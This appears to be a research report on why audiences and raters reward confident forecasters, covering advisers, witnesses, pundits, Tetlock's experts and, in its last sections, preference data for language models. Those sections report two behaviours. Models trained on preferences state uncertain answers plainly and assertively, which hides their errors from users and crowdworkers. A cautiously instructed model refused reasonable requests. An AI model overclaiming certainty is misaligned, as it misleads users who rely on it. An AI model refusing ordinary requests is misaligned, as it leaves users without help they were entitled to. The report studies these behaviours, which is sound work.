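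*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones when the situation seems uncertain. Advisers who make several predictions can also seem more expert if their confidence varies, even if they are less confident on average. This makes sense because an adviser who is 90% sure about one stock and 55% sure about another appears to be telling them apart. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students with a greater need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, were if anything more inclined to prefer the extreme adviser. The findings may conflict because enjoying thought is a different trait from stopping to question a first impression.

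### The appeal of being exactly right

People may also favor the overconfident adviser because they care more about whether a forecast is right than about how wrong it is. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) tested this in 16 studies of predictions that name a single number, such as tomorrow's high temperature. In one study, participants imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots and rated how happy they would be with various results. The average rating on a nine-point scale fell by 2.30 points between a perfect prediction and one that was off by one petal, and by at most 0.95 points for each further petal of error.

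Participants showed this preference even when it cost them money. In another study, 502 people watched two statistical models make nine predictions each and then chose one to determine their bonus. One model was exactly right six times but missed the other three by 3, 7 and 11. The other was never exactly right but avoided the largest errors. The bonus shrank with the square of the error, so choosing the second model would have earned participants about six cents more on average, but 87% chose the first.

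The invented stock advisers show how such a preference could affect a forecaster's reputation. If evaluators averaged the gaps without squaring them, the overconfident adviser would look better, with an average of 0.39 against the other's 0.46. The advantage would grow if each additional bit of error mattered less to evaluators than the last. Averaging the square roots of the gaps, for example, gives 0.51 for the overconfident adviser and 0.67 for the other. An evaluator with a perfect memory could therefore prefer the overconfident adviser. This is an extrapolation, because Dietvorst studied numerical estimates, not stated probabilities.

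People do give some weight to the size of errors, so a forecaster who is occasionally exactly right but usually far off may not win them over. Dietvorst also offered a choice between a model that was always off by one and a model that was exactly right in two rounds out of ten but off by four or eight in the rest. This time 92% chose the model that was always off by one.

Dietvorst suggests that memory may be part of the explanation. After watching a series of predictions, people may remember only whether each one was right, almost right or wrong, or at the extreme just right or wrong, and not the size of each error. Dietvorst did not test this, and notes that memory can hardly explain the petal ratings, since those participants judged each error as they saw it.

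Coarse memory of this kind would help an overconfident forecaster, but how much depends on the categories. If evaluators remember only whether each forecast was right or wrong, the two invented advisers tie, with 15 hits and nine misses each. Confident misses no longer count extra against the overconfident adviser, but evaluators would need some other reason to prefer that adviser. With three categories, evaluators might remember a rise forecast at 95% as "right", a rise forecast at 65% as "almost right", and every miss as "wrong". They would then rate the overconfident adviser higher, because they would remember how confident the adviser was only for the hits.

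## Advisers who guess weights: errors that are visible, hidden or costly to check

Price and Stone's students learned how the stocks turned out and still preferred the overconfident adviser. By contrast, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which an error damaged a courtroom witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it.

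*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two studies. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty, and in half of the versions the witness got the time wrong, claiming that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. An uncertain prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident one who didn't.

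In the second experiment, 103 people judged a confident and an uncertain witness who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but favored the uncertain one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. Although these errors weren't about the accident, participants seem to have treated them as evidence of how far they could rely on each witness's confidence.

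The calibration hypothesis, proposed by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, generalises from results like these. It proposes that people take confidence as a valid sign of being right only until they can see how well a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy, and then judge by that match instead. The Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies* summarises a talk in which Spellman described one of the tests. One source is confident about everything, and the other is confident about some things and less so about others. Both prove right at first. Then each is wrong about something, but the second source had expressed doubt about the point it got wrong. People usually prefer the source who is always confident, but after these errors they find the other one more believable.

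Judging speakers this way takes effort. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers, but children aged five and six did not. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* adds that adults who had to do a second mental task at the same time relied on the consistently confident witness, as the children did. A hurried evaluator might therefore see a confident miss and not hold it against the speaker.

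### Errors in plain view

Sah and colleagues wanted to know why the findings of the witness experiments conflicted with those of Price and Stone. They suspected that the difference depended on how easily people could compare an adviser's confidence with the actual outcomes. In their first study, 184 people, more than 90% of them students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Participants divided their confidence among 14 ten-pound bands between 90 and 230 pounds. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, then named one band and stated a confidence level, and participants could revise their answers. Better answers improved their chances of winning a $100 prize.

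The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four advisers. Two were confident, at 95% on average, and two were hesitant, at 30%. In each pair, one adviser was right about all the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five, by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. At the end, they rated the adviser on six qualities, including competence and reliability, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score. The second study repeated this free-feedback condition with 120 people.

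| Adviser | Credibility, first study | Credibility, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Hesitant and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Hesitant and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

In both studies, the confident adviser who was always wrong came last, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. But the gap of about 0.6 points between the two wrong advisers looks modest given how badly the confident one had failed. If the advisers' stated confidence had been justified, the chance of five misses in a row would have been about one in three million (0.05⁵) for the confident adviser, who claimed 95%, and about one in six (0.7⁵) for the hesitant one, who claimed 30%. Five misses therefore gave little reason to doubt the hesitant adviser's calibration.

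The hesitant adviser who was always right was poorly calibrated too. A well-calibrated adviser who is 30% confident each time would get five out of five right only about once in 400 attempts. Yet the hesitant adviser lost little credibility in the first study, and in the second the difference from the confident, accurate adviser was not statistically significant. Participants cared most about whether the adviser was right. They punished overconfidence much more than underconfidence, which should deter exaggeration as long as the misses are visible.

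Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved toward the advice. A person who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 164 has moved 14 of the 20 pounds, which gives a score of 0.7. In the first study, accurate advisers scored 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no significant difference. Being wrong hurt confident advisers' credibility more than it hurt unconfident advisers', but the study did not detect a similar difference in their influence.

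### Errors nobody sees

The second study had 377 participants, again mostly students, and only five photographs. The free-feedback group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right and, if not, how many bands off the advice was. A second group learned nothing about the adviser's accuracy, and a third could pay to find out. The table averages results across accurate and inaccurate advisers.

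| Feedback | Credibility of confident and hesitant advisers | Movement toward their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 and 3.62 | 0.72 and 0.63 |
| None | 3.54 and 3.20 | 0.93 and 0.60 |
| For sale | no significant difference | 0.77 and 0.54 |

With free feedback, neither difference was statistically significant. Without feedback, participants rated confident advisers higher and followed them much more closely. Accuracy made no difference, since participants could not tell who was accurate.

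Participants rated a confident, accurate adviser less credible when they had no feedback to check the answers against (3.54) than when feedback confirmed the answers (4.41). But they followed the adviser about as closely in both cases (0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it). Credibility ratings alone would therefore have understated how much the adviser's confidence swayed them.

### Errors that cost a ticket to find

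Participants in the third group could buy feedback on the adviser for one lottery ticket per photograph, and each photograph could earn them at most two tickets. They had to decide before each photograph whether to buy it. The feedback came after their final answer, so it could only help them with later photographs. They bought it about 22% of the time.

Participants with a hesitant adviser bought feedback an average of 1.58 times out of five, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident adviser. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Whether the adviser was right had no effect on how often they bought it.

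Checking confident advice less often is reasonable if confidence is usually justified. A person who takes an adviser's 95% at face value expects a check to find nothing wrong and would rather keep the ticket, but the same person has good reason to check a 30%. When the confidence is unjustified, this reasoning makes people less likely to find the adviser's errors.

This could distort an adviser's reputation. Suppose a confident and a hesitant adviser each answer 100 questions and get 40 wrong, and an evaluator checks their answers at the rates in the experiment, about 13% and 32%. The evaluator will find about five of the confident adviser's errors and 13 of the hesitant one's. If the evaluator assumes that every unchecked answer is right, the confident adviser will appear to have about 95 right answers and the hesitant one about 87, though both have 60. An evaluator who counted only the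 checked answers would correctly find that each adviser got about 40% wrong.

In this example, the evaluator has forgotten nothing. Readers of the dream diary saw the misses and later failed to recall them, but here most of the misses never entered the record. The adviser's reputation is inflated in the same way, and the effect favors confident speakers in particular, which the diary experiments could not show. Unchecked errors also complicate tests of selective memory outside the laboratory. If users of a chatbot recall few of its confident errors, they may have forgotten them or may never have checked the answers, and researchers can tell which only if they know what the users checked.

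People who did not buy feedback moved 0.83 of the way toward a confident adviser's answer and 0.42 of the way toward a hesitant one's. Among those who bought it, confidence made no difference (0.67 and 0.68), and accurate advisers had far more influence than inaccurate ones (0.91 and 0.50). These results are weaker evidence for checking than they appear, because participants chose whether to buy feedback, and the buyers may have been more careful people to begin with, as Sah and colleagues caution.

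Looking up when a museum opened takes a rater longer than picking the answer that sounds better. A rater who checks only the answers that sound doubtful will catch more errors in hedged answers than in confident ones. That would reward confident wording even if the rater didn't prefer it and had a perfect memory. The photograph experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, since its participants dealt with one adviser at a time and never had to choose between two answers.

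### Why Price and Stone's students were more forgiving

Price and Stone's students received feedback, so hidden errors can't explain why they preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest several other reasons. The students may have paid less attention to the results because they apparently had no money at stake and didn't have to make their own predictions about the stocks. The overconfident adviser was also only 15 percentage points more confident than the moderate one (80% versus 65%, for example), while the gap in the photograph studies was about 65 points. A small exaggeration may increase an adviser's influence without becoming obvious enough for people to punish it.

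The advisers' records also differed. Price and Stone's advisers were right about 18 of 24 stocks, so the students had to weigh hits against misses. The advisers in the photograph studies were always right or always wrong, so nobody needed to keep count. Price and Stone's experiments are more realistic in this respect, because most pundits and language models have mixed records.

Participants in the photograph studies, mostly students aged between 18 and 35, also had little chance to forget, because they rated the adviser minutes after seeing five identical verdicts. The results show that people punish confident misses they have just seen, but whether they would still do so a month later is untested. A repeat of the first study could collect half of the participants' ratings immediately and the other half after several weeks. If people forget confident misses more readily than hedged ones,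 the penalty for being confident and wrong should shrink with time, and might even reverse.

### Keeping status after a public failure

*When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) tested whether overconfidence still helps people gain status once others discover their actual ability. In three studies, group members gave higher status to people who acted confident. After receiving clear, objective information about how those people had performed, they did not rank overconfident members below people who had judged their own abilities accurately.

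Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*. The witnesses had put their confidence into words, while the people in the status studies had mostly shown it through posture and tone of voice. It is hard to take back a statement like "I'm confident that I did excellent", but someone who only sat back and spoke firmly made no claim that could turn out to be false.

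To test this, they had 444 people choose a partner for a paid quiz about recognising emotions in faces. Some participants read statements in which one candidate claimed to have beaten most people in a practice round and the other expected to have scored below average. Others watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds, one with an expansive posture and a confident voice, the other hunched and quiet. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

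| How the candidates showed their confidence | Chose the confident candidate before the scores | Chose the confident candidate after the scores |
|---|---|---|
| In writing | 68% | 40% |
| Through posture and voice | 69% | 67% |

The pattern held in a repeat with 201 people, in another with female candidates and in a third where students met the candidates in person. The written statements thus amount to a newer, mostly preregistered replication of the witness experiments. (Researchers preregister a study by publicly committing to their plan before they collect the data.)

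Participants who watched the videos did take the bad scores into account. Their rating of the confident candidate as a partner fell from 4.12 to 2.82 on a six-point scale. But their rating of the timid candidate also fell, from 3.07 to 2.45, so the confident one stayed ahead. Forgetting can't explain that lead, because participants had just read the scores.

In a further experiment, all participants watched the same silent behaviour, with one candidate nodding and tapping a tablet briskly while the other hesitated. One group believed the candidates were taking the practice quiz, and the other believed they were rating products online. After participants learned of the poor quiz scores, the share choosing the confident candidate fell from 83% to 47% in the first group and from 77% to 63% in the second. The confident candidate lost more support when participants could connect the confident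 behaviour with the failed task. This resembles Madey and Gilovich's finding about timing, since a date also makes it clear when a prediction has failed.

Language models can express confidence explicitly or only through their writing style. If Tenney and colleagues are right, a model that gets the date wrong should lose more credibility for writing "I'm certain that it opened in 1911" than for writing "It opened in 1911", because only the first explicitly states the model's confidence. The date in the second sentence is just as easy to check, but the only sign of confidence is the lack of a hedge, which readers might take as a claim of certainty or just as a way of writing. The experiments don't show which, because the candidates in the written condition stated their confidence outright.

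## Pundits and their audiences: baseball predictions on Twitter and Tetlock's political experts

Participants in the photograph studies had to deal with whichever adviser the researchers gave them. A pundit's audience can leave at any time, so its size roughly indicates what people want from a forecaster. If audiences punish confident errors as those participants did, bold pundits who are often wrong should struggle to keep a following.

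Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, tested whether they do. The two economists, then doctoral students at Washington State University, were inspired by Jim Cramer, a television host who told viewers in 2008 that the bank Bear Stearns was fine, a week before it collapsed. They chose baseball predictions over stock tips because every game ends with a winner, whereas a stock has no final date, and a pundit whose pick has fallen can always tell people to wait longer. In Madey and Gilovich's terms, a prediction about a game is two-sided, so its failure is hard to miss.

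### From a billion tweets to 1.6 million predictions

Starting a week before the 2012 Major League Baseball playoffs, Smith and Wooten collected every tweet that contained a team's name, nickname or city. They got more than a billion tweets, most of which contained no predictions. To find the predictions, they wrote a large table of search patterns. One simplified example matches any sentence saying the Bears will "destroy" or "annihilate" the Dogs, even with extra words in between, unless "not" or "won't" comes before the verb. They kept adding patterns until the table matched every form of prediction they had seen on Twitter. They found 1.6 million predictions, the vast majority made the day before the game.

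They then scored confidence by the strength of the verb, using a published ranking that places "shock" above "startle" and "startle" above "surprise". A tweet saying the Bears would "destroy" the Dogs counted as confident, but one saying they would "beat" them did not. An account's confidence rating is apparently the share of its predictions that used strong wording.

Smith and Wooten studied Twitter accounts whose profiles claimed sports expertise. They classed an account as professional if Twitter had verified it, which at the time meant that the owner was well known enough to attract impersonators, and as amateur otherwise. They then used a regression to estimate how follower counts varied with one feature of an account while holding others constant, including the account's age, how often it tweeted and how much it engaged with other users.

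The table combines their estimates with averages from a university press release carried by Science 2.0.

| | Professionals | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 47% | 45% |
| Average confidence rating | 0.480 | 0.313 |
| Extra followers for consistent confidence | almost 17% | almost 20% |
| Extra followers for perfect accuracy | about 3.5% | 7% |

For a professional with 10,000 followers, consistent confidence would be associated with about 1,700 more followers, and a perfect record with about 350 more. Both effects were statistically significant.

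### Broadcasters or audiences?

Smith and Wooten included amateurs to separate what audiences want from what television networks choose. Networks may hire confident pundits because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that viewers want them, so the popularity of confident professionals could reflect the networks' choices. Amateurs on Twitter have no network or newspaper to please, and their followers choose to follow them. Confidence went with a larger following among amateurs too, so Smith and Wooten concluded that the demand for confidence comes from the audience.

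The argument is reasonable, but broadcasters may still be partly responsible. Professionals sounded much more confident than amateurs on average, as one would expect if networks also select for confidence. Years of watching loud television pundits may also have taught sports fans to expect experts to sound that way.

### What a follower count measures

The result is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because a large audience might encourage a pundit to show off. Accounts gain followers over years, so most followers had probably chosen an account before they saw any of these predictions, which came from a few weeks in one autumn. The tweets can explain that choice only as a sample of the account's usual style. People who write "destroy" may also be livelier in other ways that attract followers and that the regression did not measure.

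Verb strength is a crude measure of confidence because a verb like "destroy" describes the margin of a win rather than its probability. A fan could be 55% sure that a team will win and still expect any win to be a rout. Smith and Wooten say they measured how confident the pundits sounded, because they couldn't know how sure the pundits were.

The accuracy figures have a different problem, which is that some rest on very few predictions. The sports broadcaster Mike Greenberg got two of 13 predictions right (15%) and had a confidence rating of 53%. Someone guessing at random on 13 even contests would typically land about 14 percentage points above or below 50%. Records this short mostly reflect luck, and a regression tends to understate the effect of a variable measured this noisily. Followers also had little skill to reward if hardly anyone can predict playoff games better than chance. The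 contrast between 17% and 3.5% is therefore weak evidence that audiences don't care about accuracy, though it is still striking that sounding confident went with more followers when about half of the predictions failed.

Smith and Wooten report the effects of confidence and accuracy separately, but the calibration hypothesis predicts that the effect of confidence depends on accuracy. Confidence should help pundits who are usually right and hurt those who are usually wrong. A regression could test this by estimating the effect of confidence separately for accounts with good and bad records, ideally over several seasons.

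Followers may also want something other than good forecasts. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, remarks that for sports pundits, being right about the next game matters much less than getting people to tune in. The economist Robin Hanson argues in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) that most people care little about accuracy, because predictions are often a way to side with an ideology or display authority. A fan who follows a brash pundit for fun may still judge the pundit's record accurately. The second link in the chain requires people to overrate confident sources, and a follower count doesn't show whether they do.

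### Tetlock's 284 experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had much better measures of both confidence and accuracy. Over almost 20 years, he asked experts to predict political and economic events, then checked what happened. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong* gives 82,361. The larger number is roughly three times the smaller, probably because experts gave a separate probability to each of a question's three possible outcomes.

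Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes Tetlock's method. Tetlock might ask an expert whether a government would lose ground, keep its position or grow stronger at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes, so 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination.

In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. They divide the experts into two overlapping groups. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything and were far more likely to call an outcome "certain" or "impossible". "Foxes" drew on many sources, doubted themselves more and forecast better. The groups did not differ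 in qualifications, political views or access to secret information.

In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that experts who are 90% confident are right about 70% of the time. According to the interview, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning when she ran for president, and the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. When she lost, the first group's Brier penalty was 0.49 and the second group's was at least 0.90. A single election can't show that 95% was too high, which is why Tetlock needed thousands of forecasts.

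In Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock deliberately chose difficult and controversial questions and left out ones experts would have found too easy. Experts would presumably look less overconfident on a fairer mix. Caplan's objection is a good reason not to treat the gap between 90% and 70% as a general fact about experts. It matters less for comparing famous experts with obscure ones, as long as both groups faced equally hard questions.

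### Fame, overconfidence and error

Tetlock also found that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight", as quoted in The New Atlantis. In *Expert political judgment*, Tetlock (2006) reports that balanced thinkers, who tended to weigh one side of a question against the other, were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one, these are moderate tendencies with many exceptions.

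Neither number directly measures the correlation between fame and overconfidence. If balanced thinking were the only connection between them, the expected correlation would be weak, about 0.37 × 0.28 = 0.10. The actual correlation could be higher, because fame and overconfidence may also affect each other. Tetlock suggests that overconfident experts may be more quotable and more inclined to seek attention.

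Journalists often turn this into a stronger claim. Begley writes that fame was the best predictor of accuracy, "the more feted by the media, the worse". But an expert can be overconfident without being wrong more often, like Price and Stone's extreme adviser. A Brier score would still rank that expert below a better-calibrated one who predicted the same outcomes. Whether famous experts are "less accurate" therefore depends partly on whether accuracy means picking the right outcome or giving it a sensible probability.

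Tetlock also sometimes comes close to the stronger claim. In *The problem with punditry*, published in The Jerusalem Post, he writes that the qualities that make foxes more accurate also make them less popular. This claim is about thinking styles, so some foxes could still be famous and some hedgehogs unknown.

Tetlock's experts took part anonymously, so the public could not have rewarded or punished them for these forecasts. The link between prominence and overconfidence must come from how they behaved elsewhere or from the kind of people they were. Their anonymity also suggests that they were not overconfident just to impress an audience. However, *Forecasting Tournaments* points out that the study was not designed to encourage the best possible performance, and some experts might have been more careful with more at stake.

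According to the Jerusalem Post article, Tetlock thinks hedgehogs succeed because no society has a widely trusted way to keep score of pundits. Even people who value accuracy can't tell that they are giving it up when they switch from a dull fox to a charismatic hedgehog. They are in the same position as Sah and colleagues' participants who received no feedback and followed confident advisers closely.

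### Competing to sound certain

Markets for advice can produce overconfidence even when memory plays no role. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, report three studies of advisers trying to sell their advice. Several advisers competed for customers in the first study, while each adviser had one customer in the second. Advisers were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. Competition had the same effect in the third study, where some advisers were better than others.

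A 2009 press account of Moore's work, quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, explains how the escalation happened. Customers had to guess people's weights and could buy advice. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser favored. More confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers responded by making their answers increasingly precise as the game went on. The escalation disappeared when customers could only accept or reject advice from a single adviser.

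In later rounds, the customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, as the calibration hypothesis predicts, but their preference for confident advisers outweighed this.

An adviser in such a market can have reason to claim more confidence than they feel. If rivals claim to be 80% sure, an honest adviser who says 60% may sell nothing, much as a cautious entrant may have no chance in a contest that rewards only the winner. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note recent research suggesting that advisers sometimes exaggerate knowingly, because they expect to be rewarded for confidence or penalized for uncertainty.

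Preference training is similar when a rater must choose between two answers. The hedged museum answer loses only if a firmer one is beside it. A user who gives a single answer a thumbs up or down is more like the customer with one adviser. If the analogy holds, side-by-side comparisons should reward firm wording more than separate ratings do. But Radzevick and Moore's advisers were people who chose how to compete, so their results only suggest that this is worth testing.

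### Why a spectacular hit can be a bad sign

An audience that looks for whoever predicted a surprising event can also end up admiring overconfident forecasters. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Those who do are more likely to be people who overreact to whatever signal they have seen, as Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

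Suppose crashes occur in five out of 100 quarters. A careful forecaster predicts two crashes and gets one right. A reckless forecaster predicts a crash in 40 quarters chosen at random, and should get about two right and 38 wrong.

| | Careful forecaster | Reckless forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes correctly predicted | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | 1 | 38 |
| Crashes missed | 4 | 3 |
| Total errors | 5 | 41 |

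Anyone who judges forecasters only by whether they predicted the crashes that happened will prefer the reckless forecaster. People who first hear of that forecaster on the news after a crash never heard the false alarms, so they have none to forget.

The survey data fit this pattern. Denrell reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six, also had the worst overall record, with forecasts off by 41.5% compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came closest to the actual outcome in the last period by predicting high inflation when most others expected it to be low. Sohn credited a visit to a jeans producer that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

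A hostile review on Daily Speculations, an investors' blog, gives more detail. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and measured how often each forecaster's prediction was also that far from the average in those cases. The correlation between this measure and the forecaster's average error was 0.53. The review objects that this is only natural, since forecasters who often make extreme predictions will have larger errors. That is true, but it is also Denrell and Fang's point that a count of extreme hits partly measures how often someone makes extreme predictions. The review's more serious complaint is that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, a period that may have contained few independent surprises, and that one unusual analyst could stand out by chance.

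Tetlock's hedgehogs seem to fit the same account. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock, they get some far-fetched predictions right but many others wrong, including forecasts of a global depression and of the Dow Jones share index reaching 36,000.

### Does anyone remember the misses?

Twitter followings and sales of advice suggest that audiences reward boldness, but neither measures what people remember. A pundit could have the same number of followers whether those people forgot the confident predictions that failed, never saw them, or remembered them all and stayed for the entertainment.

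Writers on punditry often assume that audiences forget failed predictions. Smith and Wooten's article includes a box about PunditTracker, a website that graded about 120 pundits. According to the box, bold calls usually fail and people quickly forget them, while the few that succeed are unusual and memorable. This is almost exactly the first link in this report's argument, that evaluators selectively remember confident hits, but the box cites no memory test. It also mentions that pundits report their hits far more often than their misses, which is the Jeane Dixon effect.

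Denrell likewise says that people admire bold forecasters because "we remember that they hit". The magazine's introduction to the interview goes further and claims that laboratory studies confirmed that such people are remembered for their hits. But Denrell and Fang's abstract presents the two experiments as evidence about forecasting ability and doesn't mention what observers recalled.

Smith and Wooten's method could support a proper test of selective memory, because tweets are dated and games have known results. Researchers could pay fans to read a feed of real predictions throughout the playoffs, in which half of the confident predictions and half of the mild ones turn out to be right. A month later, they could ask the fans which predictions they remembered and how often each pundit had been right. Because the researchers would know what every fan had read, they could tell a forgotten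 miss from one the fan never saw.

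## What preference datasets show about human raters

Preference datasets record the two answers a rater compared and which one the rater chose, so researchers can check how often confident wording wins. This makes them more direct evidence than a pundit's follower count, which doesn't show why people follow the pundit. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) checked the four public datasets used to train an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Two came from OpenAI, one comparing answers to questions and the other comparing summaries. The third, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, compares an assistant's replies. The fourth, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, is synthetic, as its name indicates, so its choices may not reflect human taste at all.

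### Hedges and strengtheners in chosen and rejected answers

Zhou and colleagues had already collected answers from nine language models and written search patterns for the ways those models express confidence. The patterns covered 105 hedges and 76 strengtheners, which are phrases that express greater certainty, such as "I'm certain that". The team revised the patterns until more than 90% of a random sample passed a manual check. They then compared how often hedges and strengtheners appeared in the answers raters had chosen and in those they had rejected.

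| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Hedges and strengtheners were both slightly more common in the rejected answers than in the chosen ones, though the researchers had expected the opposite for strengtheners. Both differences were statistically significant. Since every pair has one chosen and one rejected answer, these rates imply that an answer with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time and an answer with a strengthener about 48%.

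On those totals, raters disliked the two kinds of wording almost equally. The evidence that they disliked hedges more comes from direct comparisons, in which raters chose hedged answers 8% less often than answers with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain statements, which contain neither. They also chose plain statements 9% more often than answers with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favor of certainty, but it would be just as accurate to say that raters preferred plain statements to both.

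### Why removing the hedge is enough

Whether a preference for plain statements leads to overclaiming depends on how readers interpret an answer like "It opened in 1911". The experiments with quiz partners did not settle how readers interpret such answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with 25 people in the United States. Each person saw 106 questions about national capitals, along with the first few words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's". They decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. Because the questions were difficult and Marvin's answers were hidden, they had little but the wording to guide them.

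People relied on Marvin 89% of the time when its reply began with a strengthener, 86% when it was a plain statement, and 10% when it began with a hedge. Some expressions led to rates in between.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

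With 25 participants, one person's decision moves a phrase's result by four percentage points, so small differences between phrases mean little. But adding a hedge to a plain statement clearly changed people's behavior a great deal, while adding a strengthener hardly changed it.

Suppose a model is unsure about 100 questions and gets half of them wrong. If it hedges every answer, users who behave like these participants will rely on about ten answers, five of them wrong. If it states every answer plainly, they will rely on about 86, 43 of them wrong. Preference training can therefore produce overclaiming just by removing hedges, even if the model never writes "I'm certain". The reward model trained on these four datasets penalised hedges.

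The size of the effect depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual people a similar task in English and in French, German, Japanese or Mandarin. Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on the same answer in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so they may see less doubt in a hedge, and removing it would matter less.

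### Assertive answers and missed errors

Raters could also reward confident wording because they overlook the errors in it, as Hosking and colleagues found when they gave five models hidden instructions about tone. The cautious instruction told the model to answer as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and the assertive one as if it were very knowledgeable. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The table compares the rates of errors marked by crowdworkers with those from the researchers' own checks.

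| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were about twice as likely as the cautious ones to contain a factual error, but crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often. Even if every error they marked was real, the crowdworkers caught only about 57% of the faulty cautious answers and 9% of the faulty assertive ones.

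Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers. Like the people who had to give up a lottery ticket to check an adviser's guess, they may have looked up mainly the claims that sounded doubtful. Or they may have looked up very little and judged the answers by their tone. The error rates fit either explanation.

Answers that the third group found more assertive also got higher quality ratings from the second group, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues caution that the causation could run either way, since good answers may sound more assertive because they are good. The question's wording makes that explanation more likely, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and people presumably find good answers more persuasive.

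At the same quality rating, answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B were more assertive than those from Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Cohere had trained Command on preference scores by a different method. Hosking and colleagues see this as preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning may increase assertiveness more than quality. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

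### Unpopular wording or worse answers?

Besides changing the tone, Hosking and colleagues' cautious instruction raised the share of answers in which the model refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%, and the answers tended to be shorter. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater may give this answer a low score for reasons other than its hedging.

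Zhou and colleagues' counts have the same problem. The second most common hedge in their collection of model answers was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which is close to a refusal. Models' hedged answers to multiple-choice questions were also right less often (32%) than their answers with strengtheners (53%).

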